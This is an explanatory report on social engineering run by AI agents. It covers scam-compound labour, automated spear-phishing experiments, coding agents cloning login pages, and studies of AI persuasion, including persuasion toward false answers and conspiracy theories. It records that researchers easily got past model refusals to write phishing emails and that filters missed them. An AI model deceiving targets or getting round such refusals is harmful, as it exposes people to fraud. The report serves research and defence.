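# Social engineering run end to end by AI agents: evidence, costs and defences

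## Social engineering and the human labour behind it

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving money, access or information. An attacker doesn't need to break a password if somebody will hand it over. Official definitions differ in breadth. The narrow ones in NIST's *social engineering* entry, part of the US standards agency's glossary, cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The broadest also covers unauthorised access and fraud, and includes the method, gaining the target's confidence and trust. The broad definition is needed to cover scams, because a scammer often wants only a payment.

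Until recently, a convincing social engineering attack needed a person to study the target, write to them, keep the conversation going and ask for the money. AI systems can now do parts of that work. The effect of automating all of it depends on what the work consists of and who does it today.

The best-known form of social engineering is phishing, in which the attacker sends many people the same fraudulent message. NIST describes authentic-looking but bogus emails that ask for information or send the reader to a fake website. Spear phishing uses a message written for one particular person, and vishing is phishing by phone or other voice call. A US federal rule on staff training, which the website ATO Pathways reproduces, adds several more forms. Pretexting means inventing a situation that makes the request seem reasonable. Baiting means tempting the target with something, quid pro quo means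 offering a favour in return, and tailgating means following someone through a restricted door. Real attacks usually combine these techniques.

### One attack, stage by stage

In an invented case, a fraudster wants a payment from a small company and looks for one where a single person pays the invoices. The fraudster chooses a family firm that fits kitchens, where Marta keeps the books, because its website lists four staff and gives her job title. The fraudster then researches the target and learns from public pages which timber merchant supplies the firm, that a large order is under way and that Marta runs half-marathons.

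The attacker first emails Marta as "Daniel", who is supposedly new in the merchant's accounts office and has a harmless question about a delivery. Daniel is a persona, the invented identity that an attacker presents to the target. Marta answers, and over the next two weeks Daniel builds trust by replying promptly, sorting out a small mix-up over an invoice and asking how her race went. He then tells her that the merchant has changed banks and asks her to pay the £18,400 now due into the new account, which she does.

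The account belongs to a money mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on. In this last stage, called the cash-out, the mule takes a commission and forwards the rest the same afternoon, and after a few more transfers the fraudster can spend the money.

Quite different frauds follow much the same order. In the job scams that *Anansi* (2026) covers, the scammer promises easy income, takes the target through a fake interview, builds trust, asks for a "refundable" fee for training or equipment, and disappears. Some attacks skip stages. Bulk phishers do almost no research, build no trust, and usually make their request in the first message.

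### AI agents and four degrees of automation

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot built on one answers a message and then waits. An AI agent uses the same kind of model in a loop. Given a goal, it chooses a step, uses a tool such as a web search or an email account, reads the result, keeps notes and chooses the next step, without a person directing each one. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as able to carry out complex tasks autonomously, and counts automated profiling and social engineering among the malicious uses of language models.

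"AI-powered scam" can mean anything from a spell-checked email to a fraud that nobody is watching, so it helps to separate four degrees.

| Degree | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes, polishes or translates text on request | Choose the target, send the messages, hold the conversation |
| Approval | Proposes each step and carries it out once a person agrees | Read and clear every step |
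| Supervision | Runs many conversations at once | Watch all of them and step in where needed |
| Unattended | Does every stage from choosing the target to making the request | Set the goal and start the system |

In Marta's case, a fraudster who uses AI only for drafting asks a model to tidy Daniel's English and does everything else by hand. Under approval, an agent finds Marta and writes to her, but the fraudster must approve each email before it is sent. Under supervision, the fraudster monitors two hundred personas like Daniel and takes over when a bookkeeper grows suspicious. In the unattended version, the fraudster gives the agent a goal and checks later to see who has paid.

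Only the unattended degree of automation counts as end to end. An attack still counts if a human gang moves the money afterwards, because the definition does not cover cash-out. Drafting and approval do not count, because a person reviews or edits the output before it reaches the target. Supervision does not count either, even though nearly every message may go out unread, because the operation can grow only as fast as it finds people to watch the screens.

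### Who does the work in a large scam

One person could manage the fraud on Marta, but the largest scams employ thousands. Romance-baiting takes a lot of labour because the scammer spends weeks building a relationship before steering the victim into a fake investment. Criminal groups run it from scam compounds, guarded sites where the workers are often trafficking victims lured abroad by false job offers.

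*A Wicked Problem* (2026), by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates of at least 300,000 scam workers from 66 countries, but warns that detailed data are hard to get, partly because the authorities do not screen many of the people who get out. Wu (2026), in *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border*, reported from a site of about 197 acres where 10,000 people had worked. Sites of that size may be becoming less common. Deccan Chronicle's *Scam Networks Shift To Smaller Operations* (2026) reported in November that the Financial Action Task Force, the global money-laundering watchdog, finds that networks are moving into apartments, hotels and leased office floors as enforcement tightens. The watchdog cautions that the decline of the big compounds should not be taken as a decline in the criminal networks.

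*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on the division of labour inside scam operations, and also reports a week-long experiment with an AI agent. Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 held higher or more specialised posts and included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers use these accounts to describe romance-baiting in three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker.

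The Hook stage covers first contact and screening. Workers open conversations in bulk, either by pretending to have reached a wrong number or through dating and social media profiles, often using identities their bosses have bought. In the first few exchanges they must collect a set list of facts, including the person's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decides whether to continue. It looks for people who have money and are open to manipulation, and treats loneliness and quick replies as signs of that openness. Workers drop people who have little money to lose, rarely answer or keep expressing doubts.

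The worker builds trust by messaging the target every day for weeks or months in the role of a persona, usually attractive, wealthy and self-made, and brings up investing only gradually. Much of what the worker writes comes from playbooks. One Malaysian survivor recalled scripted dialogues that workers "just had to copy and paste", along with training in personality types and in how to give the target "emotional value". Such scripts let a compound put new arrivals to work quickly, even if they aren't good at conversation.

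In the Sinker stage, a senior specialist takes over and extracts the money. The victim sees false profits on a fake investment platform and may withdraw a little money, which makes the platform seem credible. The specialist then presses for larger sums. The researchers found that 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs between staff. Some of the staff who had built the relationships with victims never saw the theft, including one who said, "I do not know how they cheat the money."

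Scam compounds rely on quotas. *Cyber Slavery Infrastructures* (2025), a study of trafficked Indian workers, reports a daily target of at least 50 new contacts per worker. Other bosses set targets in money, and the amounts vary widely. A Bangladeshi survivor told OHCHR of an 18-month contract that required $200,000 in profit, or about $365 a day, while a Thai survivor reported a target of $9,500 a day. Workers who fell short were fined, beaten or sold to another compound. Shifts lasted more than 16 hours and sometimes 19.

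Gressel and colleagues mapped a single division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched, and staffing data that human resources personnel confirmed. They found that 87% of the staff, or roughly 260 people, worked on Hook and Line. The remaining 13% handled the Sinker stage, management, money laundering and technical systems. The 87% is the most important figure for automation because those staff spent their days typing messages, largely from a script, and a language model might take over that kind of work.

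The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily operations, to polish tone, translate, or draft a reply from the pasted chat history. These uses count as drafting in the table. Fewer than 35% described pilots that went further, such as one operator using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported software that ran the whole Line stage, let alone the whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. That comparison dates from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

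The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and spoke only to people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. This was the decent way to do it, but the sample is not a random one of the workforce and probably leaves out many who are still inside. For safety the researchers made no recordings, so the quotations rest on notes taken during and just after each conversation. Two researchers coded a shared subset of the interviews and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement is not evidence that the accounts were accurate. The five victims interviewed all came from one Chinese peer-support group, and are too few and too alike to tell us much about victims elsewhere.

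The paper's abstract applies the 87% figure to "scam labor" in general, but the figure describes one division, and the same team identified more than 500 suspected sites across four countries. It also counts workers, so it does not measure how much of the takings depended on the other 13%, and insiders regarded the Sinker stage as too critical to automate. The broad pattern of specialised work is better supported. Survivors who spoke to the UN also described specialised work units, and *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) lists separate units for recruiting targets, developing scripts and transferring money.

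### Reach and attention

One of the two limits on a workforce of this kind is the number of people it can approach. If each of the roughly 260 conversational staff in the Myanmar division had met a quota of 50 new contacts a day, together they would have opened about 13,000 conversations a day. To double that, the bosses would have needed about 260 more staff, with more beds, guards and recruiters to match. They would also have had to house those staff in a building, which police can find.

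The other limit is how much attention each target gets. *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (Associated Press and FRONTLINE, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar. He had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift, he chatted with more than 100 people at once. Even a sixteen-hour day, split evenly among 100 people, leaves less than ten minutes for each.

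Koorimannil's case also shows how far software can raise the first limit while a person still operates it. Using tools built on American AI models, he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, according to records he smuggled out. That is about 1,700 a day, more than thirty times the daily quota of 50, though many may have received little more than an opening message.

With a fixed number of workers, more time spent on one conversation leaves less for finding new targets. Scripts save some of that time, and screening saves more, so workers drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical in the first few exchanges. Two weeks of friendly emails to Marta made sense for £18,400, but a fraudster with other bookkeepers to write to would probably not have spent that long for £300.

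## Automated research on targets and written lures

A worker who chats with a hundred people in a shift has no time to research any of them, so attackers used to reserve spear phishing for targets worth the effort and send everyone else the same message. Software can now do the research and write the message for a few cents per target. Researchers on three projects have built complete systems of this kind and tested them on real inboxes. All three projects measured success by click-through rate, the share of recipients who click the link.

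In the best-known experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 volunteers from around universities (*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, preprint 2024, journal version 2026). In the largest, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues emailed about 7,700 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). The smallest, in Maroni's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano (*Artificial Scams*), had two groups of 28 students.

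### From an address to a sent email

An attack starts with a name or an email address. The Braunschweig and Milan systems started with only an email address. Heiding's volunteers had also given their university and field when they signed up, which made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common. An attacker with only a list of email addresses would not have those details.

The software then searches the web for information about the target. In Heiding and colleagues' system, an AI agent ran searches, opened pages and stopped once it had enough material, usually after two to five sources. Czybik and colleagues used a simpler program that fetched the top five search results for each address and had a small model discard everything that did not concern the target. Of the 7,741 employees in Braunschweig, 3,731 had no public information linked to their address, so the researchers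 could send them only generic messages.

Matching the information found to the right person is the hardest step. Maroni tested each stage separately, starting with addresses from the email archive of the collapsed energy company Enron. The software's list of possible names included the right one for 91% of Enron's own addresses, which follow a regular pattern, and for 47% of the outside addresses in the archive. Maroni then built a second test set from the personal websites and blogs of 200 people. The software found the correct LinkedIn profile in 57% of these cases and somebody else's in 11%. For Instagram, the figures were 35% and 26%. When the software had to choose a single name for the target, it was right about half the time.

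These mistakes carry forward into the profile and the message. In the same tests, the email topic the software chose suited the profiles it had found in 86% of cases, but the actual person in only 51%. Maroni still judged 94% of the finished emails to be well written. Heiding's agent did far better at finding people, probably in large part because of the sign-up form. It produced an accurate and sufficient profile in 88% of cases, a thin profile of the right person in 8%, and a profile of the wrong person in 4%.

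A language model then writes the email from the profile. In Braunschweig, a model also picked the sender from a set of invented academic identities. People still did some of the work. Heiding's team wrote, once, the detailed instructions that the model followed for every target. Czybik's team read all the emails before sending them, as the ethics of the experiment required, and removed four with inappropriate content, which they suspect the model had made up. An attacker would probably skip this check, and four bad emails among several thousand would make little difference.

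Most commercial models declined when Heiding's team asked outright for a phishing email, but the researchers got past this with little effort, and no model refused to research a target. Phishing requests are hard for companies to screen because a good phishing email and a legitimate one can contain the same words and differ only in the sender's intent. Czybik's team ran openly available models on their own hardware, where no provider sees the requests.

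Spam filters did little better. The recipients' ordinary filters blocked none of Heiding's AI-written emails, though they blocked several generic emails in pilot tests, which the team then dropped or reworded. In Braunschweig the university set its filter to let the exercise through, but the researchers report that its commercial filtering system flagged only one of the 3,949 emails when exposed to them. Phishing filters look partly for suspicious wording, and a well-written conference invitation has none. The attack's reused sender names would have been a better clue.

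Finally, the system records who clicked, using a unique link in each email. Heiding's team designed it to use these records to improve later emails, but they report no test of whether this works.

### What the experiments found

Heiding and colleagues randomly divided their volunteers into four groups of about 25. A generic email adapted from real spam had a click-through rate of 12%. An email by human experts and the fully automated emails each reached 54%, while automated emails that two of the researchers had checked and edited reached 56%. The checking took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds per email, compared with about 34 minutes to research and write an email entirely by hand.

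In groups this small, one person's click changes the rate by about four percentage points, so the difference between 54% and 56% is not meaningful. The similar rates also don't establish that software and experts are equally effective. Thirteen of the 24 people in the expert group clicked, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 35% to 72%, so either method could be twenty points better than the other. The advantage of tailored emails over the generic one is large enough to be clear even in a sample this small.

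The results from Braunschweig were lower throughout, and emails personalised by hand did clearly better than those personalised by software. Czybik and colleagues recorded click-through rates of 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalised automatically and 24.2% for emails that a researcher had personalised by hand. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person (4.1%) or a model (3.7%) had written them. A model therefore helped the attacker mainly by tailoring an email to each person, rather than by writing a better mass email.

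The paper describes the automated emails as almost tripling the click rate, but the generic group used for comparison consisted mostly of people with no public information, who clicked less than their colleagues did. The researchers had also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, and 32 of them (5.3%) clicked. Personalisation roughly doubled that rate.

Both teams found the emails cheap to produce. Czybik's system processed 4,010 people in about 50 hours on one graphics card, at a cost of about $120, or three cents per person. The researcher who wrote by hand needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 people. Heiding's team paid about four cents per email to use commercial models.

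In Milan, 8 of the 28 students who received a personalised email clicked, compared with 1 of the 28 who received a generic one. The direction agrees with the larger studies, but differences between the groups weaken the comparison. Maroni recruited the personalised group through courses on cybersecurity and machine learning, and these students had agreed to take part. The university's IT department supplied the generic group, which received its email about three weeks later.

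### Why one study finds parity and the other does not

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 volunteers, with a $5 gift card or donation for taking part | 7,741 staff of one university, in mandatory training |
| What they expected | Targeted marketing emails | A phishing exercise at some point in the coming weeks |
| Starting information | University and field, from a sign-up form | Email address only |
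| Models | Leading commercial models of 2024 | Small open models on the researchers' own hardware |
| Human comparison | One email for the whole group | 100 individual emails, seven minutes each |
| Spam filtering | Ordinary filters, with blocked generic emails left out | Filter set to let everything through |
| What counted as a click | Pressing the link, as a share of the group | Pressing the link, as a share of emails delivered (for the 10.0%, of emails sent) |

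The recipients and their expectations probably account for most of the difference in overall level between the two studies. Heiding's volunteers had agreed to receive targeted emails, so a message about their own research field was more or less what they expected. The team had predicted that fewer than 5% would click on the generic email, but 12% did. Staff in Braunschweig go through regular phishing exercises, and a week before this one they had received a warning and links to training material. Because these conditions applied to every group within each study, they can explain why the figure was 54% in one and 10% in the other, but not why the software did about as well as people in only one of them.

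Differences in email filtering and in how clicks are counted explain even less. Letting every email through raises all the rates in Braunschweig together, and counting the automated clicks as a share of delivered emails would raise the result only from 10.0% to 10.4%.

The human emails matter much more. Heiding's experts were the researchers themselves, and they wrote a single invitation to a cross-disciplinary research project and sent it to their whole group. It suited an audience of students and academics, and the team acknowledges that it would do badly with a more mixed one. In 11 of the 24 copies, a large block of text was accidentally turned into a link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The numbers are too small to show that the mistake helped, but they make the overall click rate of 54% an unreliable benchmark. The study shows that individually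 tailored emails from a model did about as well as one well-aimed email to a narrow audience.

The Braunschweig test compared a human with the software on fairer terms. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing, using the same kind of public information and the same invented senders as the software. The researcher got 2.4 times as many clicks per email as the software did.

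That person was compared with weak models, though. The Braunschweig models had 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The team chose them partly for privacy and partly because their imagined attacker wanted to avoid detection by AI companies. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side trial, and Czybik and colleagues describe their automated result as a lower bound.

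SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* reports that the training company Hoxhunt found AI-written spear phishing 31% less effective than the work of its human experts in 2023, and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells protection against phishing and has an interest in alarming results, but Heiding's team saw a similar trend in their own emails. They would have left 71% of the 2024 emails unchanged, compared with 25% of those from a year earlier.

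The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because Heiding's team tested stronger models against a less demanding human benchmark than Czybik's team did. A current commercial model would probably close much of the gap found in Braunschweig, and might well close all of it, but neither experiment tested this. The gap hardly matters to an attacker with thousands of targets, because nobody would spend seven minutes on each one.

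### How much personal detail helps

Czybik and colleagues found that automated emails had the lowest click-through rate among recipients with the longest profiles, although one would expect an attacker who knows more about a target to write a more convincing email. They sorted recipients into three groups by the length of the profile that the software had compiled. The click-through rate was 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest.

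The paper's explanation is that the models handled long profiles badly. When given only a few facts, the models repeated them and the email stayed close to the target's work, but when given many, they paraphrased, dropped details and drifted off the subject. The measurements tend to support this, but some differences are tiny. For example, the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one.

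Another possible explanation is that people with a large public presence are harder to fool. The generic emails offer a rough check. People with the longest and shortest profiles clicked on them at the same rate, about 5.5%, so personalisation more than doubled the rate among people with short profiles but added almost nothing among those with long ones. This is evidence against general wariness, but people with long profiles may still be warier of the particular kinds of email the automated system sent. Those were mostly conference invitations and requests to collaborate, which well-known academics get a lot of, while the generic emails were about a password and a staff survey. Each comparison included only about 180 generic emails, too few to settle the question.

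The quality of the details seems to matter more than the amount. In Milan, none of the five students who were addressed by the wrong name in the email clicked, while 8 of the other 23 did. When the topic matched an interest the student had shown on social media, 7 of 14 clicked, compared with 1 of 14 when it did not. Two students wrote back to point out a mistake, one about the name and one about a supposed interest. The groups are very small, and students with visible interests may differ from the rest in other ways.

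A survey of 180 working adults in the US supports the same reading. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to judge eight AI-written phishing emails with increasing amounts of detail about their work. Participants said they would open the link in 32% of answers when the email mentioned only their workplace, and in 43% when it could also draw on their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Only the most detailed version did clearly better than the least detailed one.

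Mistakes also made participants suspicious in this survey. One noticed that the email asked for lesson plans, which they never write, and about a third of all comments on personal detail gave it as a reason for suspicion. Among people who would not have clicked, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% to 28% as the detail increased, so security teams may also receive fewer warnings about well-tailored emails. The participants knew they were looking at phishing and had supplied the details themselves, so the survey measures how much correct information helps an attacker who already has it, not how many people would click in a real inbox.

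For the fraud on Marta, this suggests that the lure was convincing mainly because it used the timber merchant's name and news of a large order, and that the half-marathon details weren't needed. It also suggests that attackers stand to gain more from improving how they match people to public information than from improving their prose.

### The page behind the link

A phishing link meant to steal a password usually leads to a copy of a login page that the target knows, and building one used to take a programmer. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) tested whether AI coding agents can build such a copy for somebody who cannot program. They asked 40 agents to copy the same website five times each, which produced 200 sets of code. They counted an attempt as successful if the code ran without errors and displayed a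 page.

Nine of the agents, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen, produced a working page every time, while sixteen never did. Most of these failures were due to limited ability, as many of the weaker models only described what to do or wrote code that needed small repairs. Only two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3, recognised the request as dangerous and refused. The paper's methods section contradicts this result by stating that no model refused. Where the researchers could record the cost, it was below two dollars per model.

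The researchers compared screenshots of the copies with the original pixel by pixel, on a scale where the closest copy scored 100% and the least similar 0%. Three GPT models scored above 90%, a fourth scored 54%, and no other model scored above 31%. These scores rank the agents but don't measure how convincing the pages are, because a copy can differ in many pixels and still fool a hurried employee, or match closely and have an obvious flaw. No people judged the pages, and the agents ran them only on a local machine, so the study doesn't cover hosting or the collection of passwords. It does show that several models available by early 2026 could build the visible part of a fake site in minutes, without a programmer.

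### What a click measures

A click shows that the email arrived, that the recipient opened it and that it was interesting or believable enough to act on. Clicks are useful for comparing two emails sent to similar people under the same conditions. They are also fairly easy to count, but some counts are wrong because some security software opens links automatically to inspect them. Maroni had to remove four such visits from the Milan results. With only 28 people per group, leaving them in would have changed the results noticeably.

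A click leads to a loss only after further steps. The victim may have to type a password into the fake page, the attacker may have to get past a second login check, and the account has to give access to something worth stealing. Malloy and Tegawende note that a click alone is often not enough to compromise a target, because security systems check links and block automatic downloads. In all three inbox experiments, the link led to a survey or an explanation of the exercise, so nobody had the chance to hand over a password. Some of those who clicked would have done so, and others would have become suspicious and closed the page.

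Nobody has a good figure for the proportion of clicks that end in a payment. Heiding and colleagues borrow theirs from legitimate marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. At their own click-through rate of 54%, a thousand emails would then produce between 3 and 43 paying victims. At the Braunschweig study's 10%, they would produce between fewer than one and about eight. The uncertainty about what happens after the click is larger than the difference between the two studies, and it affects any estimate of when such an attack breaks even. Heiding and colleagues list measuring these later steps as future work.

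Companies that run phishing exercises for their staff face the same limitation. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, which argues for counting leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks.

How much protection a low rate offers depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to get into a large organisation may need only one working password, and in Braunschweig 330 people clicked on an automated email. Even the generic emails drew 144 clicks. But 10% is a poor chance for an attacker who wants money from one particular bookkeeper and needs that person to respond.

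Click-through rates also miss frauds that work without a link. The first email to Marta asked a harmless question about a delivery to get her to reply. Three of the students in Milan replied to their personalised email, two to correct it and one to say that it was phishing. None of those replies counted as a click, but an attacker could use a friendly correction to start a conversation.

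## Persuasion in a single conversation

Once a target replies to the first message, the attacker has to persuade them to do something. Researchers can't run real frauds to test how well AI does this, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on ordinary persuasion, in which a chatbot has a few minutes to change someone's opinion or their answer to a question. Many of these experiments are far larger than the phishing ones, and the best compare AI with professional persuaders.

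### How researchers measure persuasion

In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a text conversation with a persuader, and rate the statement again. A control group talks about something unrelated, because people's ratings can change just from answering the same question twice. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their first ratings. If the adjusted average is 50 in the control group and 62 in the other group, the effect is 12 points.

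An average change of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12 or that a quarter moved by 48 and the rest didn't move, so some studies also count how many people changed sides. Researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later to find out whether the change lasts.

### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. The human persuaders were often weak, because many studies used online crowd workers with little reason to try hard.

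The most demanding test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants discussed a British policy question by text with either a person or one of several leading models, without being told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

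The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They held a tournament for 1,154 crowd workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

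| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching in the last row took two four-hour sessions, in which returning debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Across the first two experiments, the AI's average effect was 13.9 points, while the best estimate for any of the 275 people was 9.9. Of the participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

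In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either the model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the model about 21 pence more. Much of the model's lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers.

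Most of the change in opinion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A larger share lasted over a shorter period in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

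### Persuading people of things that are false

Policy questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, whereas a fraudster has to make people believe something untrue. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion towards both true and false answers, using a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, and this partner tried to steer them to an answer the researchers had picked, which was wrong about half the time. Human partners earned money when they succeeded.

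People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. The score was 62% on questions where a human partner argued for the wrong answer and 55% where Claude did, so Claude lowered scores by about twice as much. Even so, quiz takers rejected Claude's wrong answer more often than they accepted it. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than humans had, but it was not significantly better than them at arguing for correct answers. The follow-up is weaker evidence because it reused the human comparison group from the first experiment.

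Claude's advantage shrank during the quiz. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead fell by roughly one point per question, mostly on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. When quiz takers had seen through one of Claude's false arguments, they followed it on 61% of later answers, compared with 73% otherwise. Seeing through a human's false argument made almost no difference. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that an AI persuader can lose a good deal of trust when someone notices that it has argued for something false.

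Conspiracy theories are a harder test because people often keep believing them despite contrary evidence. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with AI reduced belief in them and that the effect lasted. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then tested whether such conversations could also increase belief, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). They had 3,996 Americans each talk with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about.

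A version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The study had no control group because earlier work with this method had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. People rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked them.

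These new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell below its starting level. A correction like this helps a fraud victim only if it comes before the payment.

### What makes AI persuasive

**The amount of factual material** is the explanation with the best evidence. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested models with different instructions on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

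In the comparison with experts, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the test can't show which mattered most. In a separate analysis, though, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

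Liu and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that AI is more persuasive than humans partly because it sounds certain, using words like "absolutely" and "completely". But in the expert study, the models used fewer such words than the humans did and were still more persuasive.

The restricted models are more relevant to fraud, because an AI agent posing as a person has to write like one. If "Daniel" from the accounts office answered every email within a second with 300 words, Marta would probably notice. The experiment suggests that an AI restricted this way persuades about as well as a coached champion debater, and has roughly twice the effect of an ordinary crowd worker. People in the experiment could not paste in prepared text, which workers in scam compounds do all day. The AI's speed advantage over a real scam worker is therefore likely smaller than its advantage over the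 debaters.

**Personalisation.** Early results suggested that personal data made models more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4 (*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, 2024). When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as demographic details, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 82% higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage over people was small enough to be due to chance.

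An 82% rise in odds turns even odds into about 1.8 to one, raising the probability from 50% to 64%. The journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reports that when one side was more persuasive than the other, it was GPT-4 with personal data 64.4% of the time. This compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it doesn't establish how much the personal data added. Even if GPT-4's advantage over humans is statistically significant with personal data and not without it, the two results may not differ significantly from each other.

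The 2025 experiments compared unpersonalised models with models personalised using participants' earlier opinions and up to nine facts about them, such as age and party. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one. Personalisation helped more in phishing, where it roughly doubled the click rate, because personal details make an email look as if it belongs in the recipient's inbox. In an argument about housing policy, the participant is already reading, and knowing their age doesn't make the argument much better.

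**Training for persuasion.** The same team trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models. A small model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies varied less.

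By comparison, the researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in a model's original training would add 1.6 points. An attacker therefore doesn't need the largest model and can run a small one on private hardware, as Czybik and colleagues did with their phishing system. The attacker would need many conversations with known outcomes, but a large scam operation has these in its chat logs.

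**Patience.** In the 2025 experiments, a dialogue with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. People often expect AI to persuade well because it doesn't get tired or annoyed, but there is less evidence that keeping people talking for longer helps. Conversations with the restricted AI averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, but the AI was no more persuasive. The human persuaders also showed no sign of fatigue over their run of conversations.

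None of these conversations could go beyond ten exchanges. A scammer's patience matters over weeks, so the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues is better evidence of its effect.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments with an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the combinations of model, instructions and training that persuaded people most, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

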